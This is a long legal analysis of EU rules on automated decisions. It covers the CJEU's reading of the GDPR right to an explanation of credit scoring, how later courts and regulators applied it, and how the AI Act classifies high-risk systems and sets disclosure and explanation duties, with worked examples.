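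### What the explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful". The French text of the GDPR uses a word closer to "useful" and the Romanian text one closer to "relevant", while the English and German words can refer both to the information's value and to how easy it is to understand. The Court held that these meanings complement one another, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible. The word "logic" is equally broad. The Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both meanings.

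The context supported the same reading, since the plain-language rule in Article 12 also covers answers about automated decisions. The Court gave most weight to the purpose of the right, because people can contest a decision only if they understand the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it followed the opinion of its adviser, Richard de la Tour (2024), and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

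The controller must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data, so describing what the system does in general, or was designed to do, is not enough. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller must still give an explanation even if its system is complicated.

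The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The German text of the judgment, as quoted in Blasek (2025), adds "auf welche Art" (in what way), which the English translation leaves out. A list of the data that went into a score would satisfy the English sentence taken by itself, but it would not tell CK whether her address helped or harmed her. The German text is the authentic one because German was the language of the case, and it fits better with the rest of the reasoning.

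The Court then suggested that a national court could find a profile such as CK's sufficiently explained if the controller tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed it for automated decisions in a later article, partly because it does not require anyone to disclose how the model works. The Court's wording permits national courts to accept such an explanation but does not oblige controllers to give one.

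D&B also had to deal with the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If it had withheld the profile that the operator actually used, CK could obtain it through her ordinary right to a copy of her data. If the two results differed, D&B had to explain the difference.

The Court made clear that people have a right to an explanation of an individual decision after it is made, and that this right comes from Article 15, not the recital alone. In the old academic debate on this question, Selbst and Powles were therefore right about the result and largely right about the reason. The Court neither approved nor rejected the expert's list as a whole, so national courts still have to decide how much numerical detail a person needs. The commentary *Explaining Credit Scores* argues that the explanation should cover how an agency turns raw data into the values its model uses and how those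 values become a score, but the judgment does not go into such detail.

The Court also did not say that people must be able to verify an explanation themselves, which was the Vienna court's main concern. They can check that the data about them are correct, but only an authority or a court with access to the system can establish whether the software used those data as the controller claims.

### Trade secrets

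Credit agencies have long been able to protect their methods. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held under pre-GDPR law that SCHUFA could keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret. Austria went further with a statute that generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business secret.

The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must submit the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the person may see all, part or none of that information.

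The procedure takes the final decision away from the controller, which benefits from secrecy. An authority that has the formula and other people's scores can also check whether the reasons given in explanations like D&B's fit them. The Court did not say whether a controller must submit the information as soon as it refuses a request or may wait until the person complains. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told companies in a circular to the country's financial services trade that they must give it the information if they invoke secrecy against a request, and that it can fine those that fail to cooperate.

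### A worked example

Suppose a mobile phone operator scores applicants itself on four factors and accepts those with at least 60 points out of 100. Its software rejects an applicant with 50 points, and no employee looks at her application.

| Factor | Points available | Applicant's data | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills in the last three years | None 40, one 15, more 0 | One | 15 |
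| Time at current address | Over three years 20, one to three years 12, less 5 | Eight months | 5 |
| Credit applications in the last six months | None or one 20, two or three 10, more 0 | Three | 10 |
| Age of bank account | Over five years 20, two to five years 10, less 5 | Seven years | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

She asks why. An inadequate answer might read:

> We assess every application with a recognised statistical procedure that weights payment history, address data, credit enquiries and account history according to their relevance. Your score was 50. We cannot give further details because our scoring method is a trade secret.

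Everything in the letter is true, and it resembles what OQ and CK received. But except for the score, the operator could send the same letter to every applicant. The applicant cannot tell from it which facts about her the operator used, whether they are correct, or which of them led to the refusal. The operator has also decided for itself that its method is secret.

An adequate answer might read:

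> Our software declined your application, and no employee was involved. You scored 50 points and needed 60. We used four facts about you, listed here starting with the one that lowered your score the most. A credit agency reported that you had one unpaid bill, for €85, in the last three years. Without it, you would have passed. You have lived at your address for eight months, and our records show that people who have moved recently miss payments more often. You would have passed with more than three years at the address, but not with one or two. You applied for credit three times in the last six months, and would have passed with no more than one application. You have had your bank account for seven years, for which you received the most points possible. Each of these statements assumes that the other three facts stay the same. If a fact is wrong or you want to add something, you can reply,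 and an employee who can reverse the decision will look at your application.

She would have scored 75 points without the unpaid bill, 65 if she had lived at her address for more than three years, or exactly 60 if she had made no more than one credit application. Living there for between one and three years would have given her 57, so advice to reapply after one year at the address would have been wrong if nothing else had changed.

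A much shorter letter could say only that she would have passed with fewer credit applications. That counterfactual explanation would be correct, but it would leave out the most useful fact, which is the unpaid bill. If the bill belongs to someone with a similar name, she can have the entry corrected and contest the refusal, but she would not learn about it from the short letter. A counterfactual explanation therefore works best alongside an account of the data used.

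The adequate letter does not state how many points each answer earns, although an applicant could work some of them out. If the operator regards even the pass mark as secret, it has to take the matter to the authority. The scorecard is so simple that the operator could also just send the applicant the table, which contains everything on the Vienna expert's list. The Court objected to formulas that people cannot understand, but most people can understand a score that is the sum of four numbers.

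Most current scoring models are harder to explain because their factors interact. Three credit applications might count heavily against someone who has just moved but hardly at all against someone who has not. The operator therefore cannot look up the effect of a change in a table and has to rerun the model with altered data. This takes more work, but the letter to the applicant need not be longer.

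### How authorities and courts have applied the rulings

OQ's own case returned to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which had referred it to Luxembourg. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA had sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", even though SCHUFA had no record of any missed payment. The bank said the score was only one consideration among many, but the court found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply.

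Under the judgment, SCHUFA must tell OQ which kinds of data it used, why they help to predict repayment and whether her neighbourhood affected her score. It must rank the factors by their influence on the score, say how changes in the data would have altered it and explain why 85.96 per cent counted as risky. It may keep the formula and the comparison groups secret. SCHUFA's case for more secrecy was weak because it had announced in April 2025 that it would introduce a new score that consumers could calculate themselves from twelve published criteria. PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November 2025, whereas IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, gives 19 December. The court permitted an appeal.

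Regulators have begun to enforce Article 22 as well. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes two cases from 2025. After an energy supplier turned a man down, the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when they asked. KSV1870's problem was more serious than the Hamburg company's, because it had no valid exception for making the decision at all.

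Courts now disagree mainly about who must show that a score was decisive. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a company that pays for a score is strongly guided by it, and left the scoring agency to prove otherwise. It also required the agency to explain which data it had used and how it had weighted them. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) put the burden on the claimant. It saw no basis for an injunction against scoring unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested mainly on the score.

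LG München II (2025), a lower court in the same region, dismissed a request for an explanation because it found no Article 22 decision. It also accepted that the agency could keep its algorithm secret. Dismissing the request on that ground is consistent with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but accepting the secrecy is consistent with it only if the court weighed the interests itself rather than relying on the agency's assertion.

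Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has taken a similar view of the threshold. A mail-order company had requested a man's credit score in 2019. It could use such scores to automatically refuse customers payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court had considered it enough that the score could have affected him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling in June 2026 because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about him based on the score.

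This approach follows the text of Article 22, which refers to a decision that affects someone, but the result is awkward. A person who wants to know why their score is poor before they apply for a loan can obtain the score, but cannot demand an explanation until a lender refuses them. Even then, they may struggle to prove how the lender reached its decision, since only the lender and the agency know. The presumption used in Bayreuth handles this problem better because it places the burden of proof on a party that can find out.

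The Court of Justice may clarify the threshold for a significant effect. Westphal (2025) reports in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that an Austrian dispute between a consumer group and an online retailer has raised new questions about automated risk scores and the payment options a shop offers. If refusing payment by invoice counts as a significant effect, many more online shops will have to explain individual results.

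### What the GDPR Omnibus proposal would do to Article 22

The proposal would rewrite the opening of Article 22 to state when organisations may make solely automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. The three grounds would remain contract, law and explicit consent. An organisation could rely on a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. This change matters less than the objection suggests, because decisions outside the three grounds would still be unlawful. The clause on contracts would have more effect. At present a phone operator has to show why employees could not check its applications, and the new wording would largely remove that requirement. More organisations could then automate their decisions lawfully.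 They would still have to explain the results and let people contest them, since the proposal leaves the duty in Article 15(1)(h) in place.

The rewrite may not survive the negotiations. An early Council draft appeared to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, much of the Commission's wider GDPR reform had moved into recitals and future EDPB guidance, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized. That month, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

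## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on what an organisation did to a particular person, so how banks had used the score was decisive in the SCHUFA case. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a provider must decide whether its system is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service, based mainly on the system's intended purpose. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it, and harming someone does not necessarily make a system high-risk. The Act's most demanding duties, and the right to an explanation in Article 86, apply only to high-risk systems.

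The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, which explains how the Commission reads Article 6 and applies that reading to many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the software vendor Secure Privacy, in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it should keep a record of its reasons.

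The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the delay was a major reason the AI Omnibus passed so quickly. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July and, Secure Privacy reports, promised a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by 6 December. The Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. The paragraphs discussed below are therefore from the May draft, and the Commission may still change them.

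### Regulated products and listed uses

A system can become high-risk in two ways. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) calls the first the product safety route. It covers an AI system that is a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale. Many medical devices fall under these laws and require such an assessment.

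The AI Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not have one, even if they are built into a regulated product. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on someone would have a safety function, but software that shortens waiting times would not.

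The second route matters more for decisions about people. It runs through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and access to self-employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is on that area's short list. In employment, for example, the list includes software that ranks job applicants but not software that answers new employees' questions about company policy. Credit scoring is listed for individuals but not for companies. The European Commission's draft is less clear about sole traders. The Commission first says that they count as individuals, then gives an example in which scoring the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside the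 list if the system uses only business data.

The list is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk merely because it resembles a listed use or can do as much harm. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 7 limits this power to the eight existing areas and to uses at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a new area, such as entertainment, would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

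### What the provider intends

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* is a checklist for companies that starts with whether the software is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines this intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions for use, advertising and sales material, and technical documentation.

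If employees chose every point value in the phone operator's scorecard from the previous section, the scorecard is probably not an AI system, and Article 6 does not apply. If the operator instead uses a model trained on past customers' payments, it has an AI system that evaluates creditworthiness, which is a use listed in Annex III.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so that oversight could hardly exempt a system from the category. Human involvement matters much more under the GDPR. Suppose a recruiter reads every application, uses a software ranking as one consideration and often overrides it. The recruiter's decisions probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the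 ranking software is still high-risk under the AI Act.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify, because a chatbot that drafts letters can also rank CVs. In the European Commission's view, a provider that presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, intends those uses too, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This is a bold reading, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has specified and treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately. The reading is convincing for a product advertised for every kind of office work, which includes recruitment, but less so for one whose provider never mentioned recruitment.

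Deployers can also change a system's classification. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer could take on these duties by setting up a general chatbot to rank applicants, even though the provider clearly excludes that use. The Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so it is not yet clear how much an employer can change a system's use before it becomes a provider.

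### The four filter conditions

Some software with an Annex III use does little more than clerical work, so Article 6(3) contains an exemption, which the Commission calls the *filter*. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions and does not profile people. The filter does not apply to systems that are high-risk under the product safety route.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. For example, a law firm might use software to check whether applicants appear on the bar association's register. The software returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem. It meets the condition because it establishes one fact and leaves the assessment to people. It would not qualify if it scored the applicants. The European Commission would probably refuse the exemption even to software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful",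 since such labels influence how the reader assesses a case.

A system can also qualify if it improves the result of work a person has already finished. The Commission's example is software that checks a teacher's completed exam paper for grammatical mistakes and ambiguous questions, then suggests corrections. The software may refine the paper but not replace it or make the exam harder. Software that re-marked pupils' answers and proposed different grades would not qualify, because the changes would affect the pupils' position.

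The third condition concerns software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. For example, a school might use it to compare a teacher's marks over time and flag a group of pupils who suddenly received lower marks for similar work. Someone then reviews the work and may change the marks. This is the only condition under which a system can lead a person to reconsider the substance of a decision, so the European Commission limits it strictly. The original assessment must be complete, the software may only compare it with earlier ones, and the reviewer must consider what the first assessor considered. The software should also give information about the discrepancy, because a warning alone would not allow a proper review.

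Finally, a system may prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. One example is software that gives an official the legal provisions and internal guidance relevant to a benefits claim, since it supplies general information without evaluating the claim. If it recommended granting or refusing the benefit, it would be doing part of the assessment itself.

Article 6(3) opens with a general statement that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm commentary, notes that the Commission appears to require a provider to meet one of the four conditions, however harmless its system is. This reading can also favour providers, because a system that meets a condition may be exempt even if some risk remains.

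The European Commission adds that the conditions should be interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) therefore warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

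### What profiling changes

It is a common mistake to think that the AI Act makes every system that profiles people high-risk. The last part of Article 6(3) does say that a system is "always" high-risk if it profiles people, but the sentence is about systems "referred to in Annex III". Profiling therefore matters only once a system already has an Annex III use, and its effect is to make the filter unavailable. For systems outside the product safety route, the possibilities are as follows:

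| Intended use | Without profiling | With profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex III | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| In Annex III, meets no filter condition | High-risk | High-risk |
| In Annex III, meets a filter condition | Exempt | High-risk |

Profiling changes the classification only for systems in the bottom row. A recommender that profiles a shop's customers to suggest shoes is in the top row, so it is not high-risk, however detailed the profiles are.

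The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, under which a system profiles people only if it evaluates them. Customs software that uses a shipment's route and contents to assess its risk therefore does not profile people. In the European Commission's view, sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling either, because an evaluation requires a prediction, assessment or judgement.

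This distinction is hard to apply, and the draft does not apply it consistently. The Commission classes a system that assigns pupils to schools by home address, available places and whether a sibling already attends as profiling, although this looks more like sorting by known facts than judging anyone. Yet it lets a calculator that works out a pupil's weighted average grade, which a teacher then uses to decide the final mark, use the filter as a narrow procedural task, although the average is better evidence of the pupil's performance than an address is. A provider with a similar system cannot safely rely on either example.

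A system can also fall within the profiling exception if it profiles people other than its intended subjects. The Commission describes software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions, which could meet the third filter condition. But if the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them, and the provider cannot use the filter even if the software profiles no applicants. A provider that wants to use the filter should therefore design such a tool to flag unusual decisions without rating the people who made them.

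Since most listed uses involve judging individuals, the filter will mainly help software that handles documents, appointments and records.

### Education: marks and practice

Point 3(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives students feedback while they are still learning. The Commission considers only systems that contribute to summative evaluation to be high-risk under this point.

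Software that proposes grades for an exam is therefore high-risk if those grades count towards a final mark, but software that makes the next exercise easier after a pupil gets several wrong is not. Voluntary language apps, such as one used to practise French at home, also fall outside the category unless they lead to a credential that public authorities recognise.

The same software can be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. In one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant gives students feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. The feedback is formative, but the system is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades. A provider that wants to avoid this classification should say clearly that schools are not to use the reports for grading, and should not advertise them for that purpose.

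The text of the Act makes this line less secure than the draft suggests. Point 3(b) includes evaluation used "to steer the learning process", which fairly describes what adaptive learning software does. The Commission can answer that the list is meant for systems with serious effects on a student's future, and that choosing the next exercise has little effect. But a court could find that the legislators included steering because they wanted to cover more than grades. Of the three examples, this one has the weakest support in the Act.

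Providers of adaptive software must also check point 3(c), which covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access. The Commission includes software that recommends to a school whether a pupil should move to a more advanced course, even if a teacher can overrule the recommendation. It excludes software that adjusts exercises within a course, as well as course recommendation tools that students use only to choose courses for themselves.

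### Employment: who sees a vacancy

The legislators expressly included targeted job advertisements in point 4(a) because people cannot apply for jobs they never hear about. Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing post on a social network, whose software uses people's browsing and personal characteristics to decide who sees the advertisement. The software is high-risk, and the filter cannot exempt it because it profiles users. The European Commission would also include targeting without profiling if it meaningfully affects access to jobs or could lead to discrimination.

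If the hospital's advertisement instead appears on a nursing magazine's website because of the site's subject (contextual targeting), the software that places it is not high-risk. The advertisement also reaches mostly nurses, but everyone who visits the page can see it, and the software does not use data about people to select or exclude them.

The Commission allows another exception for targeting that follows directly from objective and reasonable requirements of the job. This could cover a hospital that shows a nursing vacancy only to qualified nurses, but not one that shows it only to people under 35 because it would like a young team, since the job doesn't require that. Advertisements that promote an employer as a place to work, without mentioning a vacancy, are also outside the listed use.

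Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who uses its recommendations. A tool that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies by how well they fit her skills is not high-risk if only she sees the results and employers have no control over the tool. But if an employment agency uses similar software to decide which vacancies to suggest to her, the European Commission considers it high-risk. The calculation may be the same, but the agency influences which jobs she learns about.

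Some recommender systems are high-risk for the same reason. The Commission gives the example of a website that helps consumers find self-employed people for various tasks. If its software ranks those people for potential customers, it influences who gets work, and point 4 covers access to self-employment. A plumber who depends on the site can lose income because of a low ranking.

### Elections: persuasion as a purpose

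Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. The European Commission includes attempts to influence whether people vote at all. People must also be directly exposed to the system's output, so software that plans a party's rallies or manages its volunteers does not qualify. The provider's intention to influence voting is enough, without proof that the system changed any votes.

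Software that targets political advertising at voters is therefore high-risk, and when it profiles them, as it often will, the filter cannot exempt it. An AI tool that asks people about their views and recommends a party is also high-risk. A simple questionnaire with fixed scoring may make the same recommendation without being an AI system.

A general content recommender that shows political posts among other material is not high-risk under this point, because its provider did not build it to influence political opinions. The Commission acknowledges that it can still have that effect. General-purpose chatbots are also excluded if they have adequate safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice.

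Under the wording of point 8(b), a small party's advertising tool is high-risk but a large social network's recommender is not, even though the recommender may influence far more voters. This fits poorly with the aim of protecting elections. The Commission points to other EU laws on large platforms and political advertising, which may reduce the risk but do not make the recommender high-risk under the AI Act.

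### Assessing and registering an exempt system

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the filter, and no authority has to approve the decision in advance. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before the system reaches the market, and it must register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to state the system's purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the filter condition it meets and the reasons why it does not profile anyone. For the software that checks the bar register, a short version might read:

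> The system checks whether applicants for legal jobs are on the bar association's register. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers this use in recruitment. The system performs a narrow procedural task, because it only reports whether the details match, and our staff investigate every mismatch. It does not profile applicants, because it does not predict or judge anything about them.

The provider must be able to give this document on request to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. In practice, neither duty affects Annex III systems before 2 December 2027, when Article 6 starts to apply to them.

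When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it wanted to keep the documentation requirement but abolish registration for exempt systems, which it considered a disproportionate burden. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that this would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption too readily. The duty to register remained after the negotiations, and Secure Privacy tells providers that they still have to register exempt systems under Article 49(2).

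The amending law simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change mainly affects the technical documentation of high-risk systems. A small company that relies on the filter still has to write down why it qualifies.

The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system, but the database has a large gap because providers have to register an exempt system only if they accept that it has an Annex III use. A provider that decides its system has no such use does not have to document or register anything under Article 6(4). Providers of borderline systems therefore have a reason to argue that their systems fall outside Annex III instead of claiming the exemption. A deployer that finds no entry cannot tell whether the provider considered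 Annex III carefully or never thought about it.

### How classification goes wrong

According to the European Commission, a disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's own examples promote the excluded use. For instance, a company's terms of service might prohibit the use of its chatbot in recruitment, while its website shows a manager using the chatbot to choose the best five applicants. The limits on a system's use have to be clear, specific and the same in all the provider's materials.

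Splitting a system into parts does not avoid the high-risk classification either. A recruitment product might have one module that extracts information from CVs, another that compares it with the job description and a third that sorts the applications. The first module could qualify for the filter on its own. But if the modules together influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that divide such a task between them. A module can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the assessment of individual cases. An appointment scheduler sold with the product could meet that test, since it only arranges interviews for people the recruiter has already chosen.

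Adding a feature can also end an exemption. The European Commission would exempt software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it influences who can apply successfully, and the exemption no longer applies. That change might look like a minor product update, so providers need to reconsider the classification whenever they add a feature.

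Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can examine a system it suspects is wrongly classified. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance, even if the mistake was honest. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### The case for and against self-assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no filter, so every system with an Annex III use would have been high-risk. Parliament and the Council developed the filter during the negotiations. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organisations called for its removal. They objected that it would let developers decide whether the main rules applied to them, and would make the law less certain and harder to enforce.

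Providers have a financial incentive to find their own systems exempt, and the people those systems affect usually know too little to challenge the finding. An authority may discover a mistake only after the system has been in use for years. The vague boundaries make the problem worse, because a provider can often find a plausible argument that its system is exempt.

The European Commission now defends the filter as proportionate. Without it, software that schedules job interviews would be subject to the same rules as software that decides who gets one. The Commission also cites the written assessment, the database and the authorities' power to intervene. Even without the filter, most systems would not have faced independent checks, because Article 43 also lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance with the high-risk rules.

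The profiling exception removes much of the basis for the criticism, because it prevents most systems that judge people from using the filter. The criticism applies more strongly to two earlier decisions by the provider, namely whether its system has an Annex III use and whether what the system does counts as profiling. The provider may keep no record of the first decision, and the draft guidelines give inconsistent examples of profiling. Authorities that want to find misclassified systems will therefore have to look beyond the database, for instance by comparing what providers advertise with what they have registered.

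## What must be disclosed about a high-risk system

Suppose a hotel group buys software that ranks job applicants, a use listed in Annex III. The software company knows how the ranking works and the hotel group knows whom it rejected, but a rejected applicant may not know that the software exists. The AI Act requires the software company, as provider, to inform the hotel group, and the hotel group, as deployer, to inform the applicants. Some details also go into a public database. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

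### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with anything known to affect them
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
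- any technical means it has of explaining its output
- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- requirements for the input data and relevant facts about the training and test data, when appropriate
- information that helps the deployer interpret the output
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- measures for human oversight
- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
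- how to collect, store and read its logs, where relevant

For the ranking tool, the instructions might include how often its top ten contained the person an employer eventually hired, and a warning that it performs worse with applicants who have taken career breaks. They should also state whether a score of 70 estimates suitability or only means that the applicant ranked above 70 per cent of the others. But this information describes the tool in general, so a recruiter cannot use it to find out why the tool ranked a particular applicant 41st.

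It is unclear whether a provider must make individual results explainable. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. But the instructions must describe the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems may have none. The hotel group should therefore settle in the contract what the vendor will tell it about individual rankings.

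### Notice to workers and applicants

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The hotel group would have to do this if it used the software to choose staff for promotion. Outside applicants rely instead on Article 26(11), which requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The hotel group must therefore inform applicants even if a recruiter always makes the final decision.

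Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell people only that they are subject to the use of the system. Recital 93 adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The recital is not binding, but a deployer can follow it in a few sentences:

> We use software to rank applications for this post. A recruiter sees your rank and decides whether to interview you. If we reject you, you can ask us to explain the decision and the part the software played in it.

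The Act sets no deadline for notifying applicants, but the application form is a sensible place to do it because the GDPR notice is due there anyway. If the software also interviews applicants through a chatbot, Article 50 requires that they be told they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow a single notice to contain both disclosures.

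Article 26(11) does not cover systems that are high-risk only under the product safety route, such as diagnostic software in a medical device. For systems used in law enforcement, a separate data protection directive governs what the police must tell people.

### The public database

Articles 49 and 71 require the provider to register an Annex III system in an EU database before putting it on the market. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its input data and operating logic, and an electronic copy of the instructions for use. The provider writes these instructions for deployers, but the public can also read them, so an applicant who knows the name of the ranking tool could look up its accuracy and known weaknesses.

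Finding out the product's name may be difficult. Public authorities must register their use of an Annex III system, with summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private companies do not have to register their use, so the hotel group would not appear in the database, though a city council that bought the same ranking tool would. Article 26(11) does not require the hotel group to name the product in its notice either.

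Some entries are not public. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, without their instructions for use, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

The AI Omnibus also reduced the information that providers must supply when they register systems that use the filter, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. Among other things, providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for considering a system exempt. The European Parliament and Council describe registration as crucial for public accountability, but the public will now see which filter condition a provider relies on without learning why the provider thinks it applies.

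### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave individuals no right to an explanation. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for one. The legislators added this right as Article 86 during the negotiations.

A person can use Article 86 if a deployer has made a decision about them based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a critical infrastructure system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person's own view of the harm counts, so the hotel group cannot reject a request merely because it believes it treated the applicant fairly.

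The deployer has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, including any part played by people. For example, if a recruiter rejected someone for speaking no German, the explanation must mention it even if the software ignored languages. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* web page refers to decisions "made by" high-risk systems. This is misleading because the article covers decisions that the deployer takes with a system's help.

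The deployer must answer the applicant's request, even if only the provider understands the software. According to the European Commission, a company can be a deployer without technical control over the system, and employees who follow the company's instructions are not separate deployers. The request therefore goes to the hotel group, not the recruiter or the software company.

Other EU or national law can restrict the right, for example to protect a police investigation. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies instead where the two overlap.

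### How the two rights differ

| | Article 86 of the AI Act | Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | A person may make the decision | The decision must rest solely on automated processing |
| Technology | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any automated processing, including fixed rules |
| Personal data | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Effect | Legal or similarly significant, and adverse in the person's view | Legal or similarly significant, whether good or bad |
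| Who answers | The deployer | The controller |
| What they explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Time limit | None stated | One month, with a possible extension |

A high-risk system can inform a decision about someone without processing personal data, though this is unusual. Annex III includes systems that help arbitration bodies interpret the law. An arbitrator might ask such a system what a standard contract clause means, without entering anything about the parties, and then decide against one of them based on the answer. The losing party could have a right under Article 86 but would have none under Article 15(1)(h), because the system processed no personal data.

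Because Article 86 of the AI Act requires an adverse effect, a person may be unable to use it to get an explanation of a decision in their favour. A borrower whose loan a computer has approved can ask under the GDPR how it assessed her. To ask under Article 86, she would have to consider that some part of the decision, such as a high interest rate, harmed her fundamental rights.

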